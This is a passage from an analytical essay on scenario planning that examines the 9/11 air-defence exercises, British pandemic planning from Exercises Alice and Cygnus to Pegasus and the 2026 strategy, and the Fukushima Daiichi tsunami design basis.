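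The planners' decision probably made little difference to what happened in September. The airliner in the proposal came from overseas, like those in most of NORAD's drills, and the exercise concerned command after a crash, not how to prevent one. When Commission members asked Myers whether more intelligence would have led him to follow up the idea, he replied that "exercising alone is not enough". The military was under orders to watch for threats from abroad, and the government treated terrorism mainly as a crime. Myers did accept that such an exercise might have led someone to examine communications between NORAD and the FAA, which worked very badly on September 11.

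### Whether imagining the attack would have changed the defences

Clarke's Learjet exercise is the strongest evidence that imagining an attack was not enough. He chose a scenario, assembled the responsible agencies and found that the military had no ready way to get permission to shoot down the plane. The government could grant such permission when it had time, as it did in 1999 when a private jet flew on with everyone aboard unconscious, although NORAD never used it.

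On 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage hijacked aircraft some time after 10:10, when the fourth airliner had already crashed at 10:03. The order reached the north-eastern sector at 10:31, but officers there were unsure what it meant and did not pass it on to their pilots. The NORAD fighters over Washington had instructions only to identify aircraft. The fault was still there three years after the exercise, although a better procedure would probably have saved nobody that morning.

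A defender of the argument might reply that Clarke's colleagues never really believed in his scenario, and that leaders who had believed in it would have acted. That may be true, but then the government lacked belief or the willingness to pay, and more inventive scenario writers would not have changed that.

Money was a serious obstacle. NORAD had cut its alert bases from 26 to seven, each with two fighters ready, and some people in the Pentagon wanted to close them all. Eberhart testified that preparing for every threat that planners could think of would "break the bank". The Commission accepted that an expensive change in air defence would have been "a tough sell" before anyone had carried out such an attack, but it criticised NORAD for not studying the available intelligence or trying to make the case.

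The objection about cost is much weaker for defences on the ground and in the cabin. The Commission listed several changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and different training for crews. Another, searching the passengers selected by screening procedures, would have needed little more than a new rule. Those procedures had selected ten of the nineteen hijackers, but this affected only their checked bags. In most cases, the airline held the bags until their owner had boarded, which guards against a bomber who stays behind but not against one who intends to die. An official who took the FAA's own 1999 scenario seriously would have had a reason to search the selected passengers as well.

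The fourth airliner also suggests that awareness could matter. Its passengers learned by telephone about the crashes in New York, realised that their hijackers did not mean to land, and attacked them without any new equipment or training. The premise that imagination would have changed the defences is therefore partly right, provided that the idea of such an attack reached people who believed it and could act on it.

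Information did not always have that effect, even on the day of the attacks. Within minutes of the second crash, the FAA's Boston centre asked the agency's national command centre to warn pilots across the country to secure their cockpits. The Commission found no evidence that the command centre did so.

### The method that nobody applied

The Commission identified failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination. On policy, it found that neither President Clinton nor President Bush had responded to the attack on the *Cole* before September 2001, and that officials considered an invasion of Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda was based, practically inconceivable. The government relied largely on capabilities from the late Cold War. As for management, agencies failed to share what they knew. The FBI's acting director learned only on 11 September that his agents had been hunting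 for two suspected al-Qaeda members and had arrested an extremist who was taking flying lessons.

The 9/11 Commission wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". Its complaint was that the government had no routine for developing such an idea and acting on it. After the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence agencies had spent decades working out how to avoid another, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The Commission reduced their methods to four steps and checked whether anyone had applied them to attacks using aircraft.

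Analysts begin by thinking through how an enemy might attack. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for attacks using aircraft, either from its own point of view or from the enemy's (red-team analysis). The Commission believed that such a study would soon have identified the terrorists' main difficulty, which was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die.

Next, analysts list signs that the enemy is preparing such an attack. The Center drew up no such list, though the obvious signs would have been suspected terrorists taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators.

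The agencies then have to look for those signs. Nobody had told them to before the attacks, so they did not recognise two of them. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists training in aviation in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the government's warnings.

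The last step is to prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange earlier warning. The FAA responded to specific and credible threats, but neither it nor the intelligence agencies examined how well the whole system would withstand terrorists in control of an aircraft.

The Commission concluded that the methods had not failed but "were not really tried". It noted an important exception in analysts' work on al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NORAD's drills had a similar emphasis because their planners mostly worried that an aircraft might deliver such a weapon. Officials had imagined catastrophic terrorism but expected it to involve exotic weapons. The Center created a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

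Clarke doubted that a warning about suicide hijackings would have stood out. He testified that it would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism. This is a good reason not to fault officials for failing to pick out the report about the Libyans. It is a weaker objection to the four steps, because analysts who use them start with a method of attack and then know which reports to look for. Still, they would have needed a list of signs for every method they took seriously, and each list would have produced false alarms.

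Hindsight is a harder problem. The Commission quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". Psychologists have found the same tendency in experiments. The Commission already knew that the hijackers had taken flying lessons when it chose them as its example of a telltale sign. But the choice does not depend wholly on hindsight, because anyone who asked what the terrorists in Clarke's scenario needed would have realized fairly quickly that they needed a pilot. It is much less certain that the agencies would have found the plotters in time. Clarke himself conceded that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks, even if the new administration had adopted it immediately.

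Some critics have claimed that Vigilant Guardian hampered the military's response to the attacks. The 9/11 Commission cited Eberhart's testimony that it took about 30 seconds to adjust to the real emergency, and found that the extra staff on duty had, if anything, sped up the response.

### How far the exercises anticipated the attacks

The five questions applied to the pandemic exercises give these results.

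| | Learjet exercise, 1998 | NORAD's drills, 1999–2001 | Drill planned in July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Suicide attack by aircraft | Airliners as weapons, in some drills | Hijacked aircraft |
| Mechanism | Flight from an American airport, but in a business jet full of explosives | Mostly flights from abroad | Flights from American airports, escorted to a landing |
| Scale | One small jet | Mass casualties, but no drill matched the attacks | Two aircraft at once |
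| Capabilities | Officials discussed a shootdown and found that they had no way to get permission | Crews practised interception, with more warning | Crews and civilian agencies practised together, but only in 2002 |
| Action | Fault still present in 2001 | No defence against domestic suicide hijackings | None before the attacks |

NORAD's drills came closest to anticipating the target, so they attracted the most attention in 2004. The Learjet exercise deserves more credit. Its scenario used a smaller aircraft than the attackers did and added explosives they did not need, but the officials taking part discovered that they could not answer a question their successors would face on 11 September.

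## One scenario standing for all pandemics in British planning

A representative scenario is one case that planners prepare for, assuming that the capabilities it requires will also work in the others. A fire brigade that trains for a fire in a six-storey hotel can probably deal with one in a six-storey office block, because both require long ladders. The training is much less useful at a store of magnesium, which burns more fiercely when firefighters spray water on it. The approach works only if none of the omitted cases needs something that the chosen one does not.

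Until 2020 British planners used influenza as their scenario for all pandemics. They wrote their 2011 strategy for influenza but expected to adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an approach summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

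### Two scenarios with nothing between them

The government's classified risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In 2019 the assessors put the reasonable worst case at 820,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic, and at 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties for any other emerging infectious disease. In the 2014 and 2016 editions, the figures were 750,000 deaths for influenza and at most 1,000 for other emerging infectious diseases. COVID-19 killed well over 200,000 people in the UK, which was far below the estimates for influenza but far above those for other diseases.

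The large figure fits the assumptions of the 2011 strategy, in which half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die. Half the population was 32.8 million people, and

32,800,000 × 0.025 = 820,000.

The small figure came from SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. Britain had 368 suspected cases but only one confirmed infection, and that patient infected nobody else. In February 2013 the health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called an outbreak of this kind "likely", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department then used SARS as the only basis for its scenario, in effect assuming that there would be no larger outbreak.

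A pandemic of some other virus was not too improbable to include. In 2014 and 2016 the assessors excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. Health officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Suppose that a pandemic of another virus is only a tenth as likely, at 0.3% a year. The chance over five years is then about

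5 × 0.3% = 1.5%,

which is 300 times the threshold of 0.005%. But a scenario also had to be informative and representative of the consequences. Officials thought that influenza already represented every pandemic, so a second one would have seemed redundant.

The assessors also made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. In the influenza scenario, they left out the effect of countermeasures, which they considered hard to predict for an unknown virus. In the other, they assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would control the outbreak. Nobody considered a pandemic that contact tracing could still slow, given enough tracers.

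The division extended to the organisations involved. The health service ran a separate programme for "high consequence" infectious diseases, the official term for dangerous infections, such as Ebola and SARS, that need specialist care. Its new centres for such airborne diseases routinely provided eight beds for the whole of England. From 2008 to 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly included an assurance that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, received only interim ones from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

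### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

The government rehearsed for both kinds of outbreak in 2016, eight months apart. Exercise Alice, held in London in February, concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a highly lethal coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants debated whether to ask exposed people to isolate at home or force them into quarantine, perhaps in hotels. They also asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak.

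Alice produced 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan to expand its use, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to allocate the actions but never did. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that staff had partly completed some of them. Staff did not complete the paper on South Korea. In a review in September 2020, the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

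Exercise Cygnus, the command-post exercise held that October, simulated an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 more deaths than usual. The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then need to provide a great deal of support. Participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans. The organisers concluded that British preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

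In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, and other ministers discussed pandemic influenza in a committee of the National Security Council. They agreed to consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. These decisions addressed much of what Cygnus had left out. But the work plan that officials drew up that April omitted all three. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board responsible for the plan did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. By June 2020 the government had completed work on eight of the 22 lessons.

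### What neither exercise rehearsed

In the spring of 2020 Britain needed to test huge numbers of people, trace their contacts and, from 23 March, keep most of the population at home. No British exercise had covered any of this. The outbreak in Exercise Alice was too small to require it. It had 50 cases and 650 contacts, or 13 per case, which health teams could plausibly trace with existing staff. At the same ratio, 10,000 new cases a day would produce 130,000 contacts a day. The scenario in Exercise Cygnus started too late, when the virus had been spreading for weeks and the players could only deal with the consequences.

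Ben Dyson, a health department witness, defended the response to Alice at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). He accepted that the need to expand testing was clearly one of its lessons. But he pointed out that MERS is less infectious than COVID-19, and said that the exercise report contained nothing about testing on an industrial scale. A MERS testing plan would have been far too small for 2020, which partly excuses the officials who failed to act on the report. The choice of scenario is still hard to excuse, because people who rehearse an outbreak of 50 cases are unlikely to ask for a national testing system.

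Public Health England had organised its work on the same basis. Duncan Selbie, its chief executive, told the Inquiry that "large scale" in his agency meant a few hundred cases, and that it had never planned to do mass testing. Its job was to develop a test and pass it to other laboratories, mostly in the health service. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the Inquiry's report on testing and tracing. But it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, and widespread community testing had stopped by March. The United States had nearly the opposite problem in February 2020, because its test was faulty and laboratories were not allowed to use tests of their own.

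Lockdown was harder to foresee than mass testing. Under the 2011 strategy, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. George Osborne, the finance minister until July 2016, told the Inquiry that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for an entire population staying at home for months. He said nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it in 2020. The organisers of Cygnus can reasonably make the same defence about lockdown, but not about quarantine or the expansion of testing, since both were on Alice's list of actions.

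Hallett also found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had looked at Alice and Cygnus together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Combining the virus from Alice with the scale of Cygnus would have been enough to raise that question.

### Whether a pandemic coronavirus was foreseeable

Hallett accepts that it was rational to include both an influenza pandemic and a small outbreak like SARS, but objects that the assessors included nothing else. She argues that after SARS and MERS, a pandemic-scale outbreak of another coronavirus was foreseeable. She calls its absence from the risk assessments a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced them.

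The two outbreaks alone do not quite support this conclusion, because neither became a pandemic and an assessor could have taken SARS as evidence that health workers can contain a new coronavirus. Warnings from the time are better evidence. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that nobody should assume another SARS outbreak would be controllable. He wanted more local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its 2017 list of diseases that urgently needed research. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

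A planner could take Disease X seriously without guessing that the virus would be a coronavirus. Hallett also states her finding in a broader form that depends much less on hindsight. She writes that the government could and should have assessed the risk of a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

Katharine Hammond, who directed the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, replied that it was unreasonable to expect planning for every possible event. The British system was meant to identify capabilities through risk assessment and adapt them quickly in an emergency. Her office "did not realistically have the capacity" to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a good reason not to develop dozens of scenarios, but it is a weak argument against adding one with a death toll between 200 and 820,000. Her own method also seems to require that extra scenario, because planners identify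 capabilities by working out what a scenario would require, and neither existing scenario required mass testing.

Another defence of the planners is that specialists throughout the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett thinks it still is. But that advice ranked the dangers without establishing whether preparations for the greatest one would work against the others. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other pandemics in the 2011 strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that it had been right to worry about influenza, but that a response designed for it had not worked well against a different respiratory virus.

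Several witnesses and government departments described COVID-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The term may fit months of lockdown, but it poorly describes a pandemic caused by a new respiratory virus, because some form of pandemic had topped British risk assessments since 2005. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Inquiry, more modestly, that "surprises occur" however much a government plans. He is right, but if surprises are inevitable, a country needs capabilities it can redirect, such as spare laboratory capacity, and Britain had very little.

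The government has since conceded that it should have been better prepared, a conclusion the health department repeated in a submission released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

### How much the choice of influenza mattered

Planning for the wrong virus is only part of the explanation. Officials also failed to act on the findings of their exercises, and planners assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. Either could have done great damage even if the assessors had chosen a coronavirus for their scenario.

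If officials had acted on all 22 lessons from Cygnus, social care would probably have been in a better state in 2020, because a full hospital has much the same needs whichever virus its patients have. But Britain would probably still have lacked a mass testing system, because nothing in the exercise required one.

The assumption about spread was more damaging. The 2011 strategy held that containing a new virus in its country of origin or on arrival in Britain would almost certainly be impossible, and that planners could not count on local measures to "buy time". They therefore aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Hallett observes that a well-prepared Britain would have been able to manage that many deaths rather than prevent them.

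Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, and he had not changed it in his roughly 18 months as health secretary before the pandemic. Still, his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that it was a failure. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, said that he "half" agreed, because a government also needs a practical plan for when all else fails.

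Hancock is probably right that assuming a pandemic could not be slowed was a bigger error than planning only for influenza. If planners had added a coronavirus pandemic but kept that assumption, they would have prepared for different patients and had no reason to build a testing system. Asking how to slow influenza would have required them to consider tests, isolation and limits on contact, most of which would also have been useful against COVID-19.

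But the two errors are connected. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves little time for contact tracing, so planners who consider only influenza have some reason to think containment is hopeless. SARS spread more slowly, and in 2005 Britain's Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had been effective against it without a vaccine, an effective treatment or a rapid test. A second scenario, based on a virus like SARS, would have given planners a reason to reconsider the 2011 strategy's position on containment.

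After its MERS outbreak, South Korea developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing rapidly. In early 2020 it used them to find and isolate people who might pass on COVID-19. This suggests that a rich and crowded democracy could hold the virus back for a time, though it does not prove that Britain could have done equally well.

### Exercise Pegasus and the 2026 strategy

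In September 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the risk assessment for the government, recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 assessment included broader scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases. Hallett welcomed the change but thought the work was unfinished. In her view, a proper strategy would have provided a range of responses to diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% of patients or more. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, she also asks for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and for governments to publish reports on their exercises unless national security prevents it.

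Exercise Pegasus followed in the autumn of 2025. According to National Health Executive, a trade magazine, it was the largest pandemic simulation in British history and involved every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency partnerships. A ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025) describes the scenario as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main days, spread over six weeks, covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation.

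Pegasus included the containment stage that Cygnus had skipped, which partly corrected the old assumption about spread. But its organisers again used a single disease. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), ministers answered that the lessons would apply "across a range of diseases and modes of transmission", much as their predecessors had once claimed for influenza. They added that planning for other scenarios continued.

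The claim is easier to accept for an exercise than for a national strategy. Participants can practise for only one outbreak at a time, and the organisers can choose a different disease for the next exercise. The government would repeat its earlier mistake only if it planned its laboratories and stockpiles around this one virus.

The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 document in March 2026, appears intended to avoid planning around a single scenario. It draws on early findings from Pegasus. The Association of Directors of Public Health's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026) describes a programme of gradual improvements up to 2030. According to National Health Executive, these include better mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stockpiles of the chemicals that laboratories need early in an outbreak. Healthcare Management's *Government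 publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* adds that the government wants to expand its ability to offer testing to the whole population. Such a service would be useful against many diseases, although laboratories would still need a specific test for each one.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the strategy fits what Pegasus revealed. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would take place that summer and a report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The full report does not appear to have come out by 5 December 2026, though the government still has time to meet its deadline.

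Delay and secrecy after the 2016 exercises hampered local planning. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning.

### How far the 2016 exercises anticipated COVID-19

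The death toll in the Cygnus scenario was close to the eventual one, although the real deaths occurred over several years and despite lockdowns. Its warning about hospitals and social care was also accurate. Alice involved the right family of viruses and raised better questions about how to respond, but its imagined outbreak was thousands of times too small. The government had the findings of both exercises more than three years before the pandemic.

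| | Exercise Alice, February 2016 | Exercise Cygnus, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | New outbreak of a known coronavirus | New respiratory virus, but influenza |
| Mechanism | Hospital cases with contacts whom health teams could trace | Widespread infection, already in its seventh week |
| Scale | 50 cases, far too few | 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, close to the real toll |
| Capabilities | Participants discussed testing, isolation and quarantine, but only for hundreds of people | Participants managed overloaded services but did not try to stop the spread |
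| Action | Nobody allocated the 12 actions, and staff completed only some of them | Eight of 22 lessons completed by June 2020 |

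## The design basis and the Fukushima tsunami

Engineers at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan anticipated a tsunami but underestimated its size. They had designed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), received an estimate of 15.7 metres. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake offshore caused a tsunami that flooded the site to 14 to 15 metres above the local reference sea level. The plant lost the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down.

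### How engineers set a design-basis flood

Engineers start with the record of past floods, which they take from tide gauges, chronicles and the sand that old tsunamis left inland. The record is often too short. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a study by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the earthquake history that TEPCO used for the site began in 1611. Suppose that a giant tsunami strikes a coast once in 1,000 years on average. The chance that a 400-year record contains none is

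(1 − 1/1,000)^400 ≈ 0.67.

Even on a dangerous coast, then, such a record will probably show no giant tsunami.

The engineers then choose the size and location of the earthquake that would cause the flood. They can assume that earthquakes will recur only where they have struck before, or that the largest one known in the region could happen anywhere along the same boundary between tectonic plates. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers in many countries compensated for short records by assuming an earthquake somewhat larger than the largest recorded, as close to the site as possible, but the IAEA found that engineers in Japan did not.

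A computer model calculates how the moving sea floor lifts the water, how the wave travels to the coast and how high it climbs on land. The height on land can be very different from the height at the shore, because a long wave that hits a vertical wall can rise to more than twice its incoming height. The engineers then add the tide and a safety margin to get the design-basis flood.

This method is deterministic. It produces one height and does not show how likely a higher flood is. A hazard curve gives the yearly probability of exceeding each height. An invented curve might show 1 in 1,000 for 10 metres and 1 in 10,000 for 15 metres. Over 40 years of operation, the chance of a flood above 10 metres would be

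1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^40 ≈ 3.9%,

and for 15 metres it would be about 0.4%. A regulator can choose an acceptable probability and read off the height.

A hazard curve also handles disagreement among scientists better. If experts give a theory about large earthquakes a 30% chance of being right, analysts can include it with that weight, whereas an engineer using the deterministic method has to accept or reject it. But the probabilities of the highest floods are rough because they are estimated from the same short record.

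### TEPCO's estimates

| | Height | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, 1960s | 3.1 m | The 1960 earthquake in Chile, across the Pacific |
| After the 2002 guideline | 5.7 m | About magnitude 7.5, off Fukushima |
| Trial estimate, 2008 | 15.7 m | About magnitude 8.2, near the Japan Trench off Fukushima |
| Flood of March 2011 | 14–15 m | Magnitude 9.1, across several stretches of the plate boundary at once |

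The original design figure, 3.122 metres, was the height of the Chilean tsunami measured near Fukushima. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, criticise the false precision of giving it to the nearest millimetre. TEPCO cut the site down from its natural height of 30 to 35 metres and built the first four reactors at 10 metres. This gave the buildings firmer foundations and made it cheaper to pump up cooling water. A height of 10 metres must have seemed ample for a design flood of 3.1 metres.

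In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a guideline for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. It divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and gave each a maximum earthquake based on that segment's history. Engineers could vary details of the fault, but they could not apply a larger earthquake from another segment. The IAEA attributes TEPCO's underestimate of the tsunami to these fixed sources. In 2009 TEPCO updated its data on tides and the sea floor, which raised the estimate only to 6.1 metres.

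For the 2008 trial estimate, engineers dropped the assumption about location and modelled an earthquake off Fukushima of the type that caused the 1896 tsunami, which killed 22,000 people farther north. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that a TEPCO subsidiary found a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant from the southeast. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 8.4 to 10.2 metres for the same study, but their figures are for the water at the plant's seawater intakes, while the 15.7 metres is for the flood on land at the southern end of the site.

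The close match between 15.7 metres and the real flood is partly a coincidence. Earthquake energy grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude, so the real earthquake released

10^(1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 22

times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. Its tsunami brought far more water and came over the site from the east as well. But both floods were well above the ground on which the buildings stood.

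### The evidence before March 2011

The trial estimate was based on a long-term assessment that the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had published in 2002. The Pacific plate slides under Japan along the Japan Trench, and the headquarters' seismologists judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from northern Honshu to the sea east of Tokyo. They estimated a 20% chance of such an earthquake somewhere in this zone within 30 years, and a chance of about 6% for any given stretch, such as the sea off Fukushima.

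Other evidence came from the Jogan tsunami of 869, which flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis listed it, with an estimated magnitude of 8.6 and references to 19 earlier studies. They were responding to TEPCO's defenders, who have argued that nobody had documented it until 2001, long after the plant was built. Later research used layers of sand to show how far inland the water had gone, and suggested that such tsunamis recurred roughly once in 1,000 years.

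In 2008, TEPCO used a model of the Jogan earthquake by the seismologist Kenji Satake and his colleagues to calculate a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres. This was well above the design height of 5.7 metres but below the 10-metre ground level. The Tokyo High Court later held that the possibility of a repeat of the Jogan earthquake had not made a flood above ground level foreseeable, according to a case summary in the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*. The Jogan evidence was therefore a weaker warning about the reactor buildings than the 2002 assessment, although it clearly showed that the design height was too low.

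In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government research institute, asked TEPCO why its report on earthquake safety did not mention the Jogan earthquake, and called the omission unacceptable. He was speaking at a meeting of experts advising the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). TEPCO's representative answered that the earthquake had not done much damage. The panel was reviewing an interim report on shaking, and it left tsunamis for later. NISA had been asking operators to recheck their earthquake defences since 2006, but the IAEA found that the regulator had not given tsunamis the same priority.

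TEPCO also looked for sand from old tsunamis near the plant. It found none according to one account, but according to another it found some to the north, up to 4 metres above sea level. A seismologist on a later investigation pointed out that a high cliff had stood at the site, so a tsunami would have left little trace there. In November 2010 TEPCO told an international symposium that it had confirmed the safety of its plants under the 2002 guideline, with a maximum water level of 5.7 metres. It did not disclose the 15.7-metre estimate to NISA until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

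### What happened above ten metres

When the earthquake struck, the operating reactors shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant still needed electricity to cool it. The earthquake had cut the external power lines, so the emergency diesel generators started as intended.

The tsunami then swamped the seawater pumps, which were at an elevation of only 4 metres, and flooded the buildings that housed most of the generators and the switchgear (the equipment that distributes power) in basements or on the ground floor. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that 12 of the 13 generators were lost. The remaining generator belonged to Unit 6, which stood on ground 3 metres higher, and workers used it to cool Units 5 and 6. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so operators could not monitor the reactors, and staff connected car batteries to read the instruments.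 Fuel damage began in Unit 1 within four to seven hours of the power loss, and in the other two operating reactors over the next few days.

Thirteen generators are a generous reserve only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If two generators fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If they share a basement, one flood can destroy both, however reliable each one is.

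Engineers call a sudden failure just beyond a limit a "cliff edge". A flood 10 centimetres below the floor does no harm, but one 50 centimetres above it can disable everything in the basement. A storm had already flooded safety equipment at Blayais in France in 1999. Other overloads use up a margin gradually. In the bank stress test described earlier, each unit of loss reduced capital by one unit, so supervisors could see the bank approaching its minimum.

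The earthquake's shaking at Fukushima Daiichi also exceeded the design values, but the plant seems to have survived it reasonably well. The flood disabled the plant within minutes. Buildings usually have some strength in reserve, and steel bends before it breaks. A commission of Japan's parliament suspected that the shaking had damaged cooling equipment before the tsunami came, but Synolakis and Kânoğlu could not confirm this from later reports.

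### Whether the accident was preventable

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by following international practice. An engineer who assumed that the region's largest earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast would have used a magnitude of at least 8.2 instead of 7.5. James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had also concluded in a 2012 report that the accident was preventable, and blamed NISA for failing to review TEPCO's tsunami calculations.

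TEPCO argued that the science was unsettled. The 2002 assessment did not include a fault model that could be used to calculate wave heights off Fukushima, and the Headquarters itself had expressed low confidence in parts of its forecast. The civil engineering society's guideline did not include the kind of earthquake the assessment forecast. In 2008 TEPCO's managers therefore asked the society to study the question further, and did not start building tsunami defences. Hardly anyone had expected an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9 one that struck in 2011.

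The uncertainty was real, but it doesn't justify waiting. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 0.2% a year. Suppose that an engineer in 2008 thought the assessment had only a one-in-ten chance of being right:

0.2% × 1/10 = 0.02% a year,

or once in 5,000 years. For comparison, the IAEA cites studies of several countries' design-basis earthquakes that found a median recurrence of 10,000 years. Not every earthquake of magnitude 8.2 would have flooded the buildings, so the true risk on these assumptions would be lower. Still, even a sceptic had reason to take temporary precautions while the experts argued, and the IAEA criticises the lack of such measures.

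It is harder to say which precautions would have worked. Synolakis and Kânoğlu think generators 6 metres above the ground would probably have survived, and that moving them would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That estimate looks too low. Some generators at the plant stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear had flooded, so TEPCO would have had to protect everything from the generators to the pumps. The US National Research Council also doubted that raising the equipment would have been enough.

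Two neighbouring plants fared much better. Tohoku Electric's first design estimate for the Onagawa plant, in 1968, was a tsunami of about 3 metres. Its engineers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, though they did not know how high those had been locally, and chose ground at 14.8 metres. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, and a tsunami of about 13 metres stopped just below it. At Tokai, to the south, the operator had raised its estimate after new work by the local government, and finished a wall around its seawater pumps two days before the tsunami. Two of the plant's three generators kept running. Tokai shows that an operator could act on a new estimate within a few years, but the wave there was much lower, so it does not prove that a similar wall would have saved Fukushima Daiichi.

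The accident was probably preventable. The possibility of any flood above 10 metres was enough to justify watertight rooms and a protected power supply, so TEPCO did not have to predict a magnitude 9 earthquake. It is less certain whether the company could have finished the work by March 2011.

### The court rulings

In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan held that the state was not liable to evacuees, because they had not shown that stricter regulation would have prevented the accident. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, the court thought a seawall based on the 2002 assessment would very probably have failed to stop the real tsunami. This is a good argument about a wall designed for a particular wave, but it is much weaker against watertight rooms, which would protect equipment whichever direction the water came from.

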